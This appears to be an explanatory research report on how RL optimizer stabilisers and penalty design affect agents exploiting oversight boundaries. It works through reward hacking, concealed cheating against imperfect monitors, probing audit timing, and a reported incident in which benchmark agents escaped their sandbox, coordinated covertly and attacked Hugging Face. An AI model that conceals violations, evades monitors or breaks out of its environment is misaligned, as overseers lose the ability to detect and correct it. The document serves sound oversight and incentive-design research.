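# How optimizer stability affects whether reinforcement learning agents exploit oversight boundaries

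## What are oversight boundaries, and what makes an optimizer stable?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. An *oversight boundary* is the point at which an agent's behavior starts to draw a penalty or a review. Many of the rules that agents face have one. For example, a monitor may send an AI agent's payment to a person for review only if the sum exceeds a limit.

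The optimizer is the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the agent. On its own it is often unstable, and an agent's performance can climb for a long time and then collapse within a few updates. Researchers have developed various techniques, called *stabilisers* here, to prevent such collapses. Whether a stabiliser also changes how an agent behaves near an oversight boundary depends on how it alters the mathematics of learning.

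### A driver and a speed camera

For example, an agent could choose a speed of 90, 100 or 110 km/h for each trip on a road with a posted limit of 90, where cameras fine only drivers who go faster than 100. Its reward is the speed divided by 100, minus 1.0 if it is fined, so the rewards for the three speeds are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1.

The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the policy initially chooses 90 on 50% of trips, 100 on 30% and 110 on 20%. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Here an episode is one trip with one decision, so the return equals the reward for that decision. The expected return, written $J$, is 0.77. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average, which is +0.13 for 90, +0.23 for 100 and −0.67 for 110.

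Policy gradient methods change the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. The most common estimate of that direction, in the notation of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is

$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. In words: try actions, then make each one more or less likely in proportion to how much better or worse than average it turned out. For a single decision and a softmax policy (one weight per action, exponentiated and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one), the exact gradient for each weight is simply probability times advantage, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient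 Methods*.

For the driver that comes to 0.065, 0.069 and −0.134. The advantage of 100 is nearly twice that of 90, but the push towards it is barely larger because the agent tries 100 less often. One update with step size 1 moves the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. After enough updates the agent drives at 100 on practically every trip, breaking the posted limit each time without paying any fines.

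### Observed reward, hidden reward and exploitation

The numbers the driver trains on are its *observed reward*. A *hidden reward*, which the agent never sees, can measure what the designers wanted instead. Suppose the hidden reward subtracts 0.04 for the danger of each km/h above 90 and leaves out the fine. The hidden rewards are then 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Training raises the observed reward from 0.77 to 1.0 but lowers the hidden reward from 0.69 to 0.6.

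*Exploitation* means gaining reward from the gap between what the overseers penalise or review and what the designers wanted. Near a boundary, an agent can do this by stopping just short of the edge, as the driver does, or by crossing it undetected. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of undetected crossing for *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a suite of toy grid environments that popularised the split between observed and hidden reward. In their Absent Supervisor environment, the agent can shorten its route to the goal by stepping on a certain tile. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes and punishes the agent for using the tile. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that, when the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns 47 in observed reward and 17 in hidden reward, while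 the detour earns 41 on both. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore takes the detour when supervised and the shortcut otherwise.

Oversight boundaries come in two forms. A *penalty cliff* is a point at which a small change in behaviour causes a sudden large loss of reward, such as the drop from 1.0 to 0.1 just past 100 km/h. A *review threshold* is the level an action must exceed before a person or monitor checks it. Crossing a review threshold may not reduce the agent's reward, if the reviewer finds nothing wrong or misses a problem.

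Much of the relevant literature uses the term *reward hacking*, but definitions differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a stand-in reward as unhackable only if raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this very strict condition holds over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the trained policy with a base policy, and counts a lower true reward as reward hacking. The driver meets this definition, since its hidden reward of 0.6 is below the base policy's 0.69. But if the base policy had driven at 110 on every trip, with a hidden reward of 0.3, the same final conduct would count as an improvement. "Exploitation" in the sense above does not depend on the base policy.

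### Cliffs in behaviour and cliffs in parameter space

A penalty cliff is a fall in reward when an agent's behaviour changes slightly, but researchers also use "cliff" for a fall in return when the policy network's weights change slightly, which is a cliff in *parameter space*. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted expected return against these weights for 27 standard environments. They often found places where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance along the direction of the policy gradient and then drops sharply.

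Either can exist without the other. Let the driver draw its speed from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and treat $\mu$ as the only weight. The expected return is

$$J(\mu) = \frac{\mu}{100} - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - 100}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, here the chance of a fine. At $\mu = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, each extra km/h costs about 0.03. At $\sigma = 1$ it costs about 0.39. The fine is identical in both cases, but a more random policy turns the step into a gentle slope. In the other direction, one small change of weights can alter an agent's actions in thousands of situations at once and ruin its return with no rule anywhere near. The most extreme cliffs that Sullivan and colleagues found were in easy tasks such as CartPole and Inverted Double Pendulum, which ask the agent to balance a pole and involve neither fines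 nor reviewers.

The one formal link between the two comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which proves that if a maximum is flat in parameter space, the reward around it also changes gently as the action changes. The proof assumes a bell-curve policy with a fixed spread and a reward that varies smoothly with the action. The theorem therefore does not cover a penalty cliff, such as a fine that starts at 100 km/h, and parameter-space results cannot be assumed to be safety results. An optimizer that avoids cliffs in parameter space trains more steadily, but the driver's speeds must be measured to find out whether it also produces a more careful driver.

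### Three training algorithms

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, runs the current policy to collect a batch of actions, estimates each action's advantage, and updates the policy in several passes over that batch before collecting a new one. A clipping rule, explained below, removes the incentive to move the policy far in any one round.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which estimates advantages without the extra network that PPO uses. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty.

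*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, each labelled to show which answer is better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The loss targets the same optimum as maximising reward with a KL penalty, but DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

PPO and GRPO train an agent on its own fresh samples, while DPO uses an existing dataset. This difference should matter near an oversight boundary. An agent trained with PPO or GRPO can find an unmonitored gap by chance, collect the reward and repeat the behavior, but one trained with DPO gets feedback only on behavior in the dataset.

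### The stabilisers

Several of these devices use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part.

**Trust region.** This is a limit on how far one update may move the policy from the policy before that update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) states it as a constraint:

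$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat A\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

The driver's first update has a divergence of about 0.003. Doubling the step size would make it about 0.012, so a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ allows the first and forbids the second. PPO approximates the constraint by working with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ and maximising

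$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the driver gets credit for cutting the probability of 110 from 0.20 to 0.16, but none for cutting it further on the same batch. On the next batch, the new policy becomes the old one, so the driver can again get credit for a cut of up to 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this rule and −0.39 with no restriction, where 0 is the score of a random policy.

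**KL penalty.** This is a charge, with weight $\beta$, for distance from a fixed reference policy over the whole of training:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(a)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues use this closed form to derive DPO. The name "KL penalty" causes some confusion because Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty by that name that measures distance from the *previous* policy, which this report calls a soft trust region.

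An **entropy bonus** rewards a policy for keeping its action choices random. It adds $\tau H(\pi)$ to the objective, where $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the policy's entropy and $\tau$ is the bonus's weight. For a single decision, Mei and colleagues give the best policy as $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\tau)$. A KL penalty of the same weight gives the same best policy if its reference policy picks every action equally often. An *entropy schedule* changes $\tau$ during training, usually by lowering it.

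A **warm start** begins training from weights that have already been trained to do something useful, $\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$, instead of random ones. For language models, the starting point is usually a model that has learned to imitate human-written answers. In the standard recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the same model also serves as the reference in the KL penalty, so swapping the starting model changes two stabilisers at once.

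Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularization, which subtracts the squared length of the return's gradient, scaled by $\gamma$, from the return itself. They maximise $J(\theta) - \gamma \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$. This steers training towards regions where the return changes slowly with the weights $\theta$.

### Which stabilisers change the best policy?

Some of these devices alter the objective, so that a different policy becomes optimal. Others alter only the route that training takes. For the driver, the formulas above give these optimal policies:

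| Stabiliser | 90 km/h | 100 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5, reference 50/30/20 | 55.1% | 40.4% | 4.5% |
| Constant entropy bonus, τ = 0.5 | 41.3% | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Trust region, warm start, or entropy bonus annealed to zero | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The KL penalty makes it optimal to drive at 90 km/h more often than at 100, because the reference policy did so, and to keep being fined on 4.5% of trips. The constant entropy bonus has a similar effect, since it rewards randomness on both sides of the edge. A trust region compares each policy only with the previous one, so it can slow the agent's approach to 100 km/h but gives it no reason to stop earlier. An entropy bonus leaves the optimum unchanged, as a trust region does, only if its weight goes to zero. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) points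 out that with any constant weight, the policy can never become deterministic and so never reaches the original optimum.

Gradient regularization adds a penalty term to the objective. Because the gradient is zero at a maximum, the penalty is also zero there, and a policy that was optimal before remains optimal. The penalty does affect which of several maxima training tends to reach.

A KL penalty can also move from one group to the other, because it is in effect a slow trust region when its reference keeps moving. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round. If every round runs to its optimum on an unchanged reward, $n$ rounds with weight $\beta$ lead to the same policy as a single round with weight $\beta/n$. After five rounds with weight 0.5, the driver would go 100 km/h on 62% of trips, and further rounds would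 bring that share arbitrarily close to 100%.

The route still matters, because training always stops somewhere, often well before the optimum. Mei and colleagues give an example that uses the driver's three rewards. They prove that exact policy gradient on a single decision reaches the optimum from any start, yet from one bad start it first settled on the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. For the driver, that action is 90 km/h, so a trainer who stopped after 1,000 updates would see an agent that respects the posted limit, even though the objective favours breaking it. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) report in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that about a quarter of random starts in a small grid world ended in a sub-optimal policy, and none did once they added an entropy bonus and let it decay.

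Recent practice has moved towards stabilisers that affect only the route training takes. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models describes several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop the KL penalty to a reference model. They instead limit drift from the policy that generated the samples, because long tool-using episodes make that drift the more pressing cause of failure. This kind of stabiliser doesn't change which policy is optimal, so if the reward favours acting at the edge of an oversight boundary, the whole objective does too.

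Few experiments vary the optimizer at an explicit review threshold, so much of the evidence comes from related settings: parameter-space cliffs, toy grids, and language models that learn to exploit a faulty grader. These results may not hold even from one model to another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with two related methods, DAPO and RLOO, on a deliberately flawed reward. In a model with 2 billion parameters, GRPO exploited the flaw far less than either of the others, but in one with 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest rate of hacking.

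## When does the reward itself favour crossing a boundary or stopping just short of it?

To tell whether a stabiliser changed an agent's behaviour near an oversight boundary, we first need to know which behaviour the reward favours. We use a perfect optimizer as the baseline, an imaginary agent that always takes the action with the highest expected observed reward. No training run is guaranteed to produce one, but we can work out its choices with simple arithmetic. If a trained agent behaves differently, something in its training caused the difference.

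### The enforcement condition

The arithmetic comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed offenders as people who weigh their gain against the chance and size of a punishment. Suppose a violation earns an agent $G$ more than the best permitted action, and an overseer catches it with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $F$. On average the violation is worth

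$$(1-p)\,G + p\,(G - F) = G - pF$$

so it pays whenever $G > pF$.

Only the product $pF$ matters, so an overseer can check rarely if the penalty is large. Catching half of all violations with a penalty of 50 each deters as much as catching one in a hundred with a penalty of 2,500. With people, this stops working when the fine is more than the offender can pay. An AI agent's penalty is only a number in its reward, so the developer can in principle make $F$ as large as they like.

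A developer may instead only withhold the task's reward when it catches a violation. This penalty is weak when the task has no permitted solution, because honest work then earns nothing. $G$ is the whole reward and $F$ equals $G$, so the condition becomes $G > pG$, which holds for every $p$ below 1. Even a monitor that catches 99% of violations gives a perfect optimizer no reason to stop, unless cheating lowers the reward in some other way.

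### A review that starts at 100

Now let an agent choose the size of an action, such as a payment, and earn a reward equal to that size. A reviewer checks every action above 100, catches the agent half the time and fines it 50. The expected fine is 25, so the expected reward is:

| Size of action | 90 | 100 | 101 | 120 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 90 | 100 | 76 | 95 | 100 | 125 |

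Any size between 100 and 125 is worse than exactly 100. Above 125, crossing pays.

Suppose each task has a maximum size, and these maximums are spread evenly between 0 and 200. A perfect optimizer goes to the maximum on the half of tasks where the maximum is 100 or less. It stops at 100 on the 12.5% of tasks with a maximum between 100 and 125. On the remaining 37.5%, it crosses the threshold and accepts the risk of a fine. A chart of its actions would show a spike at 100, nothing between 100 and 125, and the usual spread above 125.

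Raising the fine to 200 makes the expected fine 100, and crossing no longer raises the expected reward on any task. But the share of actions at exactly 100 rises from 12.5% to 50%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the hidden reward. If actions above 100 are the dangerous ones, the larger fine has solved the problem. If the designers wanted actions of 60 or less and set the review threshold at 100 to save reviewers' time, the agent now exploits the rule by stopping at 100 instead of crossing it.

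The agent may also be able to give up less reward by splitting one action of 200 into two of 100, which avoids review altogether. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in teams of AI agents doing company work, tested a similar setup. Agents serving a simulated customer could approve payments of up to \$20 themselves, under a total cap of \$40 per quarter. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes, and in 47 of those, several agents together exceeded it through payments that were each within the rules. This shows that a threshold on single actions can leave the total almost uncontrolled, though the counts don't show whether the agents divided the payments to avoid review.

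### Finding a pile-up in a log of actions

Economists call this pile-up *bunching* and have developed ways to measure it in tax records. The analyst counts how many people report each level of income, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from a tax threshold, and uses the curve to estimate what the counts near the threshold would have been if the threshold didn't exist. More people just below the threshold than the curve predicts is a sign that people are responding to it.

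How clear the sign is depends on the kind of threshold. At a *kink*, the tax rate on additional income goes up. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching in US tax returns only at the first kink, where the rate rises from 0 to 15%. At a *notch*, the total tax bill jumps, so a person just above the threshold takes home less than a person exactly at it. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found large, sharp bunching below notches in Pakistan's income tax and fewer taxpayers than expected above them. A penalty cliff is a notch, as is the expected fine in the example above. A fine that grew gradually with the excess over 100 would be a kink.

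A review threshold can produce bunching even when crossing it carries no direct penalty. Spain has a special tax unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunch below that figure to avoid the stricter enforcement. The response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. This fits the enforcement condition, since a review in those sectors is more likely to find something.

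The shortage of outcomes just above a threshold is as useful for judging an optimizer as the bunching just below it. Kleven and Waseem point out that nobody who responds perfectly to the tax would report an income just above a notch, where the tax bill jumps, because earning less would leave them with more money and more leisure. Yet about 90% of the wage earners in that range stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. People who had filed taxes before made this mistake less often. From these shares, Kleven and Waseem estimate that bunching among wage earners would be ten times as large if everyone responded.

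The same calculation works on a log of agent actions. In a log of 1,000 tasks like those above, the smooth curve predicts 125 actions between 100 and 125. Suppose the log has 75 there and 50 extra at exactly 100. Each of the 75 earned less on average than an action of 100 would have, so a perfect optimizer would have put all 125 at the threshold. The agent put only 50 of them (40%) there, and the other 75 measure how far training has fallen short of the reward's optimum.

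This test has limits. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which applies it to bank transactions near the thresholds for money-laundering alerts, notes that the smooth curve may be a poor assumption for some types of transaction. Payments cluster at round numbers such as 100 even without a threshold there. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the amount of bunching at one threshold is not enough to determine how strongly people respond to taxes, because it also depends on how their preferences are distributed. A pile at 100 also looks the same whether the agent is avoiding review or following an instruction to stay within 100.

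Experimenters who study agents can move the threshold and train again, which tax economists can rarely do. If the review now starts at 130 and the pile moves there while the instructions stay the same, the review caused the pile. Kleven and Waseem had one natural experiment of this kind. When a 2008 reform removed the notches for wage earners, the bunching and the gaps disappeared.

### What changes when an agent can conceal

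So far the chance of being caught has been fixed. If an agent can lower it, penalties have a second effect. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task cannot be solved. A successful task earns 1, and a monitor withholds that reward whenever it detects cheating. Concealed cheating beats open cheating if

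$$d_O - d_K > c$$

where $d_O$ and $d_K$ are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating and $c$ is the cost of concealment.

For example, suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and that cheating reduces the reward by 0.05 and concealing it by another 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.5. If honest work earns 0.7 after deductions on a solvable task and nothing on an impossible one, the agent earns more by working honestly when it can identify a task as solvable, and more by concealed cheating when it can identify a task as impossible. When it is uncertain, concealed cheating has the higher expected reward if the agent's estimated probability that the task is impossible exceeds about 29%. With these rewards, the penalty removes cheating from impossible tasks only if the monitor detects more than 90%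 of concealed cheating.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) prove that even rare random audits deter every type of agent from violations under three conditions: evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the developer can impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

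More auditing can also reduce the share of violators who get caught. Suppose an agent gains 20 reward from a violation and loses 50 if an audit finds it. The agent can give up 5 reward to conceal the violation, which cuts the chance that an audit finds it from 100% to 20%. If the developer audits 5% of actions, the expected penalty without concealment is only 2.5, so the agent doesn't conceal and is caught 5% of the time. If the developer audits 20% of actions, the expected penalty without concealment rises to 10. Concealing reduces the agent's expected loss to 7, made up of 5 for the concealment and 2 in expected penalties, so the agent conceals and is caught only 4% of the time. The extra audits still deter any agent that gains between 2.5 and 7 from a violation. But a developer who looks only at the catch rate can't tell whether violations are becoming rarer or better hidden.

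A larger fine can deter this agent too, if the audit rate times the fine is at least 75. A fine of 7,500 would be enough if 1% of actions were audited. If concealment erased the evidence completely, no fine would deter the agent, because it would pay 5 to gain 20 with no risk of being fined. Gans and Holden conclude that deterrence must then come from better evidence, a smaller gain or more costly concealment.

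Rare audits with large fines also fail easily if the agent can learn when they will happen. Suppose the agent can give up 2 units of reward to find out whether the developer will audit its next action. It then violates only when no audit is coming, so it is never fined and the size of the fine doesn't matter. If the developer audits 1% of actions, this strategy earns 17.8 on average. The developer would have to audit at least 90% of actions to make it unprofitable.

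Increasing a penalty can also fail because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group. If one attempt in a group of eight violates a rule and the other seven earn equal rewards, the violating attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, tested this by multiplying negative rewards by 4 and by 8. Most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely made the safety check that would have prevented it. Groups in which nothing went wrong contained no penalty to enlarge, and training on them still favoured skipping the check. The $F$ that shapes the policy may therefore differ from the one the developer wrote into the reward.

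### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software vulnerabilities and retrieve hidden answers called flags. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Hochberg's summary.

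Gans and Holden recount that many of the agents already had their flags but had obtained them by unauthorised means. OpenAI's grader did not check how the agents had found each flag, but the benchmark's published description led them to expect that it would, so they kept attacking other systems to learn how the scoring worked and to defeat the expected check.

Gans and Holden argue that two of their three conditions failed. The penalty was too small because the agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them no more than the credit for the task. Every earlier OpenAI model had failed on 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. When a task looks impossible, an agent expects no credit anyway, so the threat of losing it is no reason to stop. Agents that thought they were already disqualified also had nothing left to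 lose. The condition on audit timing failed because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which made it worthwhile for agents to learn about it. The third condition, reliable evidence, was met. The agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, but OpenAI observed no attempt that altered the logs its graders and monitors see.

OpenAI has since expanded its graders to reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This lowers $G$ by raising the reward for the permitted alternative. In the numerical example of Hochberg's model above, an honest report on an impossible task would need a reward above 0.5 to beat concealed cheating. The developer would also have to check some reports, or the agent could collect this reward by calling solvable tasks impossible.

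The incident is consistent with the incentive explanation but cannot confirm it. The agents were taking a test, and no one has shown that earlier training had rewarded them for this kind of behaviour. Hochberg says the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor had selected for concealment. OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of apparently impossible tasks, persistence over long tasks and messages between agents.

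### Does more training make an agent less safe?

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, generalises from the same incident to agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase reward on average, Baum argues, training favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the designers want. More training can then reduce safety, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor. Baum doubts that separate alignment training would solve this, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules only during alignment training.

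The review example shows how this could happen. If practice lowers the agent's chance of being caught from 50% to 10%, the expected fine falls from 25 to 5. Crossing now gives a higher expected reward than stopping short on every task with a maximum above 105. The share of tasks on which a perfect optimizer crosses rises from 37.5% to 47.5%, even though the rule and the fine have not changed.

In some experiments, behaviour moves in the direction Baum describes. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers trained language models on rewards that conflicted with a written set of principles and had another model judge their reasoning. As training went on, the models increasingly produced motivated reasoning, which justified behaviour the principles forbade. Hochberg describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating. After prolonged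 training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

Other evidence is mixed. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured cheating across 44 versions of AI models. Before July 2026, later versions cheated more, with rates of 95 to 100% for the most recent GPT, Gemini and Kimi models. In July the trend reversed, and several model families began to cheat less at about the same time, possibly because developers had changed how they train against reward hacking. The researchers chose July as the dividing line after seeing the data, and model versions differ in many ways besides the amount of training, so neither trend shows the effect of training alone. But the fall suggests that more training doesn't have to increase cheating if developers also change what they reward.

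MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of a model that had learned to hack its rewards. Further alignment training reduced its measured rates of cyberattacks, harmful responses and reward tampering to zero, which is evidence against the strongest version of Baum's doubt about alignment training. But Anthropic's researchers caution that the model may still have been seeking reward, and standard audits had already failed to distinguish it from the model it started from. Like the zero rates, the result of a small replication is reassuring. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used a test developed by Apollo Research and OpenAI to check whether reinforcement learning made the open model Olmo 3 care more about what its grader likes, and found no such effect.

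Baum's argument is about which behaviour the reward favours, but training may not produce that behaviour. An agent can learn to evade a monitor only if it sometimes does so by chance and earns more reward as a result. In Hochberg's simplest model, concealed cheating always takes over eventually if it earns the most reward, but it takes longer the rarer it is at first. If open cheating starts out 1,000 times as common as concealed cheating, the takeover takes three times as long as if it starts out 10 times as common. When Hochberg simulated policy gradient learning instead, concealed cheating that was very rare at first sometimes failed to spread before the run ended.

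The review threshold at 100 creates a similar obstacle. On a task with a maximum of 200, the best action is 200, which earns 175 on average. An agent that starts with small actions and gradually increases them earns more until it reaches 100, but just above 100 its expected reward drops by 25. It would have to try an action above 125 to profit from crossing, and it may never do so if it makes only small changes. It would settle at 100, or a little below if its actions are noisy, and its log would contain no violations even on tasks where the reward favours crossing.

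## Do restricted updates keep an agent away from a penalty cliff?

An agent that changes its behaviour only in small steps can settle just below a penalty cliff even when crossing it would earn more reward. Several stabilisers deliberately restrict how far an update may move the policy, which directions it may take or which weights it may change, while leaving the reward unchanged. Most of them slow exploitation without removing the reason for it. GRAFT has achieved the most complete removal of an exploit so far. In this method, the agent learns the exploit during training and the developer then deletes the weights that hold it.

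### How TRPO limits an update

An agent collects its data with the old policy, so its estimated advantages are reliable only for policies close to that one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) therefore works with a substitute for the expected return, written $L$, which assumes that the new policy will meet each situation as often as the old one did. At the old policy, $L$ has the same value and the same slope as the true return $J$. As the policy moves away, the two can drift apart, but only by a limited amount:

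$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never lower the true return.

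This guarantee would make an agent more cautious around large penalties. If making a fine 100 times larger raises $A_{\max}$ 100-fold, $C$ also rises 100-fold and the safe step becomes roughly 100 times shorter. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, which makes the steps too short to be useful. TRPO replaces the $C$-weighted penalty with a fixed limit, $\delta = 0.01$ in all the robot experiments. This limit is the same whether the worst fine is 1 or 100, so the practical algorithm loses the extra caution that the theory would provide near a penalty cliff.

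The practical version of TRPO also limits the *average* divergence over situations instead of the largest one. If an oversight boundary matters in only 1% of the situations an agent meets, and the policy stays the same in the rest, an average limit of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1.0 in that 1%. In the TRPO experiments, the limit on the largest divergence could be tested only on a pole-balancing task, where the agent learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

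In each round of TRPO, the agent acts with its current policy and estimates the advantage of each action. A numerical method called conjugate gradient then finds the direction that raises $L$ fastest per unit of divergence. A line search tries a step in that direction and shortens it until the average divergence is within $\delta$.

### Fourteen updates to the edge

The driver from the earlier examples shows what the limit does near a cliff. Let it draw its speed from a bell curve with a mean of 90 km/h and a fixed spread $\sigma$ of 5 km/h, with cameras that fine any speed above 100. For two bell curves with the same spread and means $d$ apart, the KL divergence is $d^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Setting this to 0.01 gives

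$$d = \sigma\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14\,\sigma$$

or 0.71 km/h per update. If every update pushes the mean upwards and uses its full allowance, the driver takes about 14 updates to reach the limit:

| Updates | Mean speed | Share of trips above 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 93.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 97.1 | 28% |
| 14 | 99.9 | 49% |

Because the agent approaches the cliff slowly, it receives some fines and learns from them well before its average speed reaches the cliff. In a batch of 100 trips, about two bring a fine at the start and about ten do after five updates.

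Whether the fine then stops it depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of $F$, the expected return is $\mu/100 - F\,\Phi((\mu-100)/\sigma)$, and the mean comes to rest where another km/h costs as much in fines as it earns in speed:

| Fine | Mean speed at rest | Share of trips fined |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.8 km/h | 2% |
| 0.2 | 95.2 km/h | 17% |
| 0.1 | none, the speed keeps rising | approaches 100% |

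This calculation does not involve the trust region. With a fine of 0.2, cutting $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the driver take about 23 updates instead of 7 to reach 95.2 km/h, but it ends at the same speed. If the cameras also work only half the time, the expected fine falls to 0.1 and the driver exceeds the limit in small, stable steps.

A trust region does help prevent the policy from jumping far past the speed limit in a single update. A plain gradient step has no fixed length, so too large a step size could move the mean from 90 to 120 km/h. At 120, nearly every trip brings a fine. Because the advantage compares each action with the policy's own average, a fine that falls on every trip cancels out, and the gradient points towards higher speeds again. Even a fine of 10 would not bring the mean back down, because the driver makes a legal trip only about once in 30,000.

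With small steps, the driver cannot get there from below, because the expected return falls as speed rises from its resting point at 95.2 km/h to about 104.8 km/h. It would have to make about 14 full updates in a row against the gradient. But small steps do not protect a driver that begins training at 120 km/h, because they follow the same upward gradient, only more slowly.

### What PPO's clipping does and does not limit

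PPO, the successor to TRPO that needs less computation, has no explicit limit on divergence. Its clipping rule only flattens the objective once $\rho$, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, has moved more than 20% in the direction that raises the objective. Moves that lower the objective still count in full, so later updates in a round can correct a mistake made earlier in it.

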